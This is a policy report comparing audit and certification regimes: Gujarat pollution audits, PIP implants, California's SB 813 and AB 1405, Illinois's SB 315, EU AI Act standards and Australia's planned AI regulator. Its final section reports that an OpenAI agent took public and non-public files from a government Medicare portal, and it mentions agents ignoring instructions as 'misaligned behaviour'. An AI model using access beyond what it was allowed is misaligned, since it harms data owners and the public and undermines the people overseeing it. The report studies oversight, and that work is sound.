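A survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants' average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual variation in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The threat was real, since in the year before the experiment the regulator had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off utilities at about one in ten.

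The improvement did not come from replacing bad audit firms with good ones. In 2010, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and the results held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the new rules with its own under the old ones.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment does not show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the same package. The researchers would have needed more groups for that, such as one with randomly assigned auditors but no back-checks.

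They also expected the changes to work better together. A plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the readings. Back-checks do much less if the plant still chooses its auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings the auditor business. And an auditor assigned by the regulator may not be able to afford the laboratory work on a fee of 24,000 rupees.

The bonus is a partial exception because it began a year after the other changes. Duflo and colleagues found evidence that it improved accuracy further, but they did not randomly assign it among the reformed auditors. By the second year, the auditors had also had time to learn that the back-checks were real.

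According to the study, its results may not apply to other industries or countries. Pollution is also unusually easy to check twice, since a second team can sample the same pipe.

### PIP's breast implants

Nobody took a second sample at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP needed a certificate to sell the implants under European law, so it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company, to provide one. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, a private certifier that a government has approved to assess products under EU law.

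The EU's 1993 directive on medical devices required the certifier to review the implants' design, audit PIP's quality management and return for periodic inspections. It allowed surprise visits and product tests but did not make them routine.

PIP's documents described an approved medical gel, but the company used a cheaper industrial gel in most of its implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors announced their visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial gel before they arrived. The auditors made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 without examining PIP's purchasing records or testing an implant. They could have seen from the invoices that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The French health regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP's implants.

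PIP went bankrupt, so patients sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had had her implants removed, claimed €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply.

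The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages from one. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The EU tightened the rules in its Medical Device Regulation, adopted two months after the *Schmitt* ruling. A notified body must now make a surprise audit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. For the riskiest devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a company bought matches the number of products it made, a comparison that could have exposed PIP.

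Governments now examine notified bodies more strictly, with help from the European Commission and experts from other countries, but manufacturers still choose and pay the bodies that certify their products. The stricter approval process contributed to a shortage of notified bodies, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to obtain new certificates.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

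California's SB 813, sponsored by the AI policy non-profit Fathom, began as an attempt to create something like the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2025 hearing, describes the original version, in which the state's attorney general would have recognised private organisations that could certify AI models and applications. Certification would have protected developers, and companies that used their products, from claims for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional.

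In one example from the analysis, a company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from either the company or the software's developer.

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill for much the same reason that Hadfield and Clark gave, that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard. A legal shield would therefore matter most when the standard was inadequate. This is a strong objection, but removing the shield also removed developers' main reason to pay for a voluntary certificate.

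The California Senate Judiciary Committee also worried that competition between certifiers could start a "race to the bottom". The bill's oversight was weak. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not have changed the certifier's plan. Fathom thought only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers and counted itself among them.

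Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the shield with a presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, but an injured person could overcome this with evidence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that McNerney later dropped the presumption too. A new state commission would now recognise the private assessors, which the bill renamed independent verification organisations.

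By June 2026 the bill also required the commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for best practice. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for every industry that uses AI, whereas established standards bodies can bring together thousands of experts. TechNet, a technology trade association, added that other states were planning similar schemes and might define best practice in conflicting ways.

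Legislators then removed the commission too. They passed the rest of the bill on 30 August, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, with no votes against it in the Senate.

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation (IVO). Applicants must show that they are competent and propose the tests and methods they would use. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups, but it does not have to write its own safety standard.

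No developer has to take part. The law does not require anyone "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit" before releasing a model. It also gives the IVO no right to see a developer's models or records, so its access depends on what the developer agrees to.

The developer chooses the organisation and can pay it "at reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result. The organisation must also be independent of the developer's management and reach its conclusions free from management's control.

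The agency will check auditors mainly through their applications and annual reports. The annual reports must summarise an auditor's methods and describe any funding changes that could affect its independence. The agency must also create a procedure for suspending or removing auditors, for reasons that include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

A bad finding has no automatic consequence. The law does not require the organisation to publish it or send it to the state, and a developer can still release the model. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's adherence to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do something close to this.

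The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the law as California taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to act. The law could help honest assessors stand out from bad ones, and some customers might ask for assessments. But a developer with something to hide can decline to hire an assessor.

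Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported the bill in June because it expected the state to set outcomes, such as safety and privacy, and independent experts to verify them. The final law keeps the experts but does not require the state to set the outcomes.

### A register of auditors

Newsom approved AB 1405, a companion law on auditors, the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without being on it. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that tests a model for dangerous abilities at a developer's request may therefore not need to register.

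A company that needs an audit still chooses and pays its auditor, and it can look for one on the register. The auditor's access will presumably depend on its contract with the company or on the law that requires the audit. The auditor must give the company a signed report.

AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct more closely. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The state's accountancy board would instead investigate accountants and accounting firms.

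The rule on changing jobs became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the developer later still has a reason to please it.

The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Registration fees will help pay for the register.

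For now, the register may have little to regulate. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that the state had enacted no bill requiring independent audits of AI, despite many attempts. An early version of California's 2025 frontier AI law would have required annual audits, with the results sent to the attorney general, but the final law left this out. Two bills on companion chatbots that would require audits were still before the legislature.

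### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is the first state law to require independent annual audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It applies to developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

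The developer must write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. It must then hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

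The full report is available to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the developer must publish a summary. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. This presumably refers to shares and similar holdings, because the audit fee is a financial interest too. Carahsoft lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek them.

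These fines are small for the companies involved. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, and the largest developers earn far more. A bad audit also does not by itself stop a model's release. The public summary may worry developers more, because customers and journalists will be able to read it.

The auditor's main task is also fairly limited: checking whether the developer follows the law and its own plan. A cautious company with a demanding plan could therefore receive a worse report than a careless company with a vague one. The chemical industry's certificates had a similar weakness. But the Illinois law at least specifies subjects the plan must cover, such as assessing catastrophic risks and protecting models from theft or attack.

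OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, perhaps partly because it closely follows existing laws in California and New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", because matching state laws can serve as a national standard without an act of Congress. The similarity partly answers TechNet's complaint about conflicting state rules, though the compulsory audit remains the main difference from the other two states' laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

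### Would these auditors be honest?

The new laws improve on a company's word about its own safety, but they leave out most of what changed in Gujarat:

| | Gujarat's reformed audits | California's SB 813 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a company need an audit? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Who chooses the auditor? | A random draw | The developer | The developer |
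| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer | The developer |
| What can the auditor see? | The plant and its emissions | Whatever the developer agrees to | All material it reasonably needs |
| Who checks the auditor? | Colleges that repeat 20 percent of readings | A state agency, mainly through applications and reports | The state can read its reports |
| What can follow a bad finding? | A fine, closure or loss of power | Nothing automatic | Fines and bad publicity |

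California's ban on fees that depend on an audit's result addresses only part of the conflict of interest. If an auditor charges a developer $2 million a year regardless of its findings, a harsh report does not reduce this year's fee, but the developer can hire another auditor next year. The first auditor then loses $2 million a year and may struggle to replace the client because there are so few frontier developers. Assigning auditors at random removes this pressure because the developer cannot reward leniency with more work.

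Licensing auditors may not solve the problem either. Gujarat's ordinary system already had qualification rules, compulsory rotation and the power to strike off auditors, yet auditors still filed false readings. These safeguards work only if somebody discovers that a report is false. California's agency can act on complaints and on findings in annual reports, but SB 813 does not require anyone to repeat an auditor's tests. The Assembly committee's account of the Illinois law does not mention repeat tests either.

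AI auditors face some pressures that auditors in Gujarat did not. The Gujarat pollution reports went to the plant and a regulator that hardly read them, whereas in Illinois the public will see at least a summary. An employee could also reveal that an audit missed something serious. These pressures should help with large, obvious failures, but less with a test that an auditor quietly left out.

Under a draft federal bill, the government would supervise the auditors more closely. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026, would have CAISI license independent verification organisations. Large developers would have to hire one twice a year and give it unredacted records. CAISI would review the results and could suspend an organisation's licence or refer a developer to the attorney general. But the developer would still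 choose its auditor from the licensed organisations.

In its June framework for regulating AI, Anthropic recommends something closer to Gujarat's central pool, with government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. The framework would also leave evaluators largely free to publish their concerns, as long as they protect confidential information. Illinois could go further by collecting audit fees from all the large developers and assigning the auditors itself.

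Random assignment requires several qualified auditors to choose from, and there may not be enough of them for AI yet. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. These groups have an interest in delaying compulsory audits, but the timetable supports their concern. Illinois developers will need auditors from 1 January 2028. California has until the same date to decide who qualifies as an independent verification organisation, and its register may not open until a year later.

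## Europe and Australia: technical standards under a public AI regulator

Auditors need criteria to audit against, and the new American state laws leave most of the technical detail to developers and auditors. In the European Union, private standards bodies write that detail at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets binding requirements in general terms, and public authorities enforce them. The EU has used this method for ordinary products since 1985, but the AI standards came so late that it postponed part of the Act.

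### How a European standard gains legal effect

Under this method, a law sets only "essential requirements". It might require that a toy not choke a small child, and a standard then gives the dimensions of a test cylinder that no loose part may fit inside. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

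The Commission first sends a formal request to one or more of the three standards bodies that EU law recognises. For AI it chose CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Experts from the member countries draft the text. Anyone may comment on the finished draft during a public enquiry, and then the members normally vote on it. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. Authorities then presume that a firm following the standard complies with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

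The standard is still voluntary. A firm can meet the law in its own way, but it then has to demonstrate its compliance entirely by itself, which is hard for a small company.

Following a standard does not exempt a product from the AI Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Because a failure could produce carbon monoxide, the software counts as high-risk even if the manufacturer markets it only as a way to save gas, applies harmonised standards and checks the product itself.

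Under the Act, providers still assess their own compliance for most of the stand-alone uses on its high-risk list, such as software that ranks job applicants. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, the kind of private certifier that approved PIP's breast implants. Where no outsider examines a system before it goes on sale, a vague standard would leave the provider to judge the system against its own reading of the law.

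### From Article 17 to EN 18286

Article 17 of the Act shows how a requirement becomes a standard. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, with written policies and procedures for subjects such as design, testing, data, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents. For example, a company with 40 employees that sells software for ranking job applicants must have procedures for testing the software before, during and after development, but the article does not specify what an adequate procedure looks like or what records would convince an inspector.

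ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, was an obvious candidate for filling in this detail. ISO and the IEC had published it in 2023, and companies had begun to use it. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as an example. Adopting the standard would have saved a lot of drafting.

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act define risk and in the purposes of their management systems. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and in a management standard those objectives are largely the organisation's own. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

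If the ranking software rejects qualified older applicants too often, a company thinking about its own objectives might record a small risk of lawsuits and accept it. The Act requires the company to consider how likely the applicants are to be harmed and how seriously. ISO/IEC 42001 also asks firms to assess effects on individuals, but a company could satisfy the standard without giving those effects the priority that the Act requires.

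CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. They opened the draft for public comment in late October 2025, and the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, calls it the first harmonised standard supporting the AI Act. Providers that implement it are presumed to comply with Article 17.

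The presumption covers only that article. The company in the example could follow EN 18286 and still break the Act by training its software on poor data, because a separate article deals with data.

The Commission assesses drafts against a checklist, which says that requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests should be reproducible. Requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. This last criterion fits products such as toys better than it fits Article 17, which is entirely about how a company runs itself. The Commission evidently did not treat the mismatch as an obstacle, since it cited the standard.

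### Missed dates and a postponed law

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for the AI standards. The Commission asked for standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and wanted them by 30 April 2025. In 2025 it replaced this request with one that matched the final law. The new request covers data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

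In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of individual standards, and how the standards fitted together. The committee missed the original deadline about two months later.

That October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the key standards available by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these texts for information and final comments. This was probably faster, but it gave most of the experts less say, and broad agreement among experts is one of the main reasons for using a standards body.

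Part of the delay came from the subject. Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards bodies are best at settled problems. If so, JTC 21 had a difficult assignment. The committee also began work on the request while politicians were still negotiating the law.

If standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect. In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

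On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of simpler digital rules, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. The AI part, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI so that harmonised standards and other support could be ready, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Rules for stand-alone uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

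The postponement may have lasting effects, because the high-risk rules will apply to a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore start selling its ranking software in November 2027 and stay outside these rules until it changed the design significantly. Many AI products change too often to stay exempt for long, but a stable and profitable one might do so for years.

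Enforcing the rules on time would also have caused problems, because companies would have had to guess what authorities wanted, and small ones would have found this hardest. But the Commission could have supplied the missing detail itself and chose not to, so a private committee's delays helped determine when a public law would apply. No public evidence shows that anyone slowed the work deliberately, but the minutes are confidential, so outsiders would struggle to find out.

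### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, published a study of JTC 21 in January 2025. It found that 55 percent of the 143 members it counted came from companies or consultancies. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry that September. According to the Ombudsman's opening letter, the group objected that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC disclose who the members were and whose interests they represented, that the minutes were secret, and that big technology companies prevailed.

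The Commission replied by citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had sent the experts in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be roughly right. An independent consultant whom the Observatory counted on the business side might have answered the questionnaire as an "independent". People who fill in a questionnaire about inclusiveness may also differ from those who ignore it. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the results are on an online platform that requires a login.

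The Commission cannot settle the question either. It told the Ombudsman that it holds no official statistics on the members' backgrounds, and that the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A code of conduct also discourages participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent. Officials may therefore have to judge whether a standard protects the public without knowing who paid the people who wrote it.

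The Commission defended the industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialised knowledge and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It rejected the Observatory's suggestion that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

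This is a good argument against excluding industry experts but a weak one against naming their employers, since a committee could publish affiliations and still keep every member. The Commission's only answer on disclosure was that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

Public money helps other groups take part. The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), for their work on standards of all kinds. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group. Small Business Standards, which also receives EU grants, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It represents small firms' interests against those of large ones, though small AI providers may also prefer lighter requirements.

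CEN and CENELEC answered that they had done more than usual to inform the public about this work. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group, the public enquiry and a newsletter on inclusiveness, coordinated by ETUC, that had about 500 subscribers. But the newsletter says that all ongoing standards projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

### Two rulings on private rules with public force

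The argument over secrecy depends on whether harmonised standards are law, a question the EU's Court of Justice addressed in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed rock that swelled beneath a new youth centre in Dublin and cracked its floors. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for such materials, and an Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private body had written.

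The Court ruled that it could. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, because publication gives it legal effects. This was acceptable partly because the Commission controls the process by requesting the standard, monitoring the work in detail and checking the final text.

The Commission has described that control in different ways. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content they [the standards bodies] produce" and could only endorse or reject the finished text (European Commission, 2025). When the Ombudsman quoted the 2016 judgment to it, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers without a vote, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months. Once a standard has been cited, the European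 Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

The second case was about public access to standards. Standards bodies claim copyright in the texts they sell. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online for free, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, but in March 2024 the Court ruled that the Commission had to release them, because people have an overriding interest in reading the law that applies to them.

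The Commission reads this judgment narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the ruling covers neither drafts nor minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, considered the question still open. She wrote in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court took no position on whether the public interest might also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

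The Commission's distinction between a draft and a law is reasonable, but it means people can read the rules freely only after the decisions are made. The public enquiry helps by opening the draft to comment earlier, though it doesn't reveal who argued for which requirement. On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency around the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

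### A faster route for general-purpose models

The standards described so far cover high-risk uses of AI. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models matter more for frontier developers. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also manage "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

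The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice on how to do this, rather than wait for JTC 21. About a thousand companies, academics, campaigners and others contributed. Work began in September 2024, the Commission published successive drafts, and the final text appeared in July 2025. Even this was about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

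Commitment 8 shows how detailed the Code is. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. For the risk that a model helps hackers, for instance, an executive might own the risk, a separate team might monitor it, internal auditors might check both, and a board committee might oversee them all.

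This resembles the layers of control in the White House Accord, which most of the same companies signed a year later. The Code also leaves a lot open. The Commission published that report on how to interpret Commitment 8, including a checklist, more than a year after the Code appeared. The Code also lets developers define how much systemic risk is acceptable, within limits that the Commission can question.

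Unlike the Accord, the Code has a regulator behind it. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but this power is only a few months old and has no real record yet. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year, that is up to $300 million, a hundred times the largest single penalty under the Illinois law. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will support the AI Office, which has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

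| | Harmonised standards for high-risk AI | Code of Practice for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nearly three and a half years from the request to the first citation | Less than a year |
| Participation | Experts from national standards bodies; confidential working papers; public enquiry on each draft | Independent experts in charge; about a thousand contributors; published drafts |
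| Detail | Meant to allow objective, reproducible checks | Mostly procedures, with developers setting their own risk limits |
| Legal effect | Presumption of compliance after citation | Helps show compliance, but gives no presumption |

The comparison of speed is slightly unfair to JTC 21. The Code's drafters had to cover only a handful of companies and could finish the text without a vote of national members, while JTC 21 has to write requirements for thousands of firms selling everything from hiring software to medical devices. The Code's procedures were also easier to write than reproducible tests. If JTC 21 finishes its standards, they may be more useful to an inspector than the Code.

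The Code also gives the Commission more direct influence. The Commission chose the people in charge, decided whether the result was adequate and now enforces the law behind it. This avoids some of the problems of a committee whose members' employers are unknown, but it puts a lot of trust in one institution. The Ombudsman also inquired into possible gaps between the Act and the Code, including on energy consumption (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). She closed that inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

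The Act treats the Code as a temporary solution. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, developers who follow it will gain a presumption of compliance, which the Code cannot give them. The two may therefore work in sequence, with a quick code first and a slower, more exact standard later.

### Australia's plan

Australia's proposal followed the OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. On 18 June 2026 the agent took information from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files, and that the incident affected other federal and state data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the episode unacceptable.

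On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate "Australian AI Standards" for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. These would be legal duties, closer to the EU's essential requirements than to the standards that ISO or CEN publishes. According to Piper Alderman, companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. They would also have to respond to changes in standards and rules.

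Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space", according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. That is somewhat exaggerated, since the EU's AI Office could already enforce rules against many of the same companies. But compulsory independent evaluation would go further than the voluntary arrangements in the United States.

The bills were still being written in November, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026), and the government had not said when the duties would begin or how it would define a frontier AI company. It could base the definition on the amount of computation used to train a model, as the EU does, or on revenue, as Illinois does. It could also use a model's measured abilities, which would track the danger more closely but would require a reliable test to determine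 whether the law applied.

Incident reporting is likely to be central to the law, but the government has not decided what counts as an incident or as reporting one "rapidly". The reports are meant to include "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The regulator could receive thousands of trivial reports if companies had to report every time an agent ignored an instruction during testing, but it would not learn of near misses that might have warned it if they had to report only break-ins at other organisations.

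A parliamentary committee wanted to encourage openness by expanding "limited use protections", which restrict the government's use of volunteered information against the company that provided it. A developer that finds a rogue agent on a government server might then call the authorities the same day instead of consulting its lawyers for three months. But a careless company could also report early mainly to protect itself. The announcement did not mention these protections, although the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore them.

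That recommendation was one of 18 from a review of the OpenAI incident, and the government accepted them all. Another was to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. A court would have to decide which steps were reasonable, and published technical standards would be an obvious guide. The government has not said who would write standards detailed enough for this. The ministers' statement refers to global standards as they evolve, which suggests that Australia may rely largely on standards written by others.

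Officials said that Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments of models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Unlike the auditors in California and Illinois, a public tester would not depend on developers for its fees. But the government has yet to decide how much access developers must give it to their models and commercial secrets. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, also wants the government to set capability requirements for the testers, and its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where those people were in the plan.
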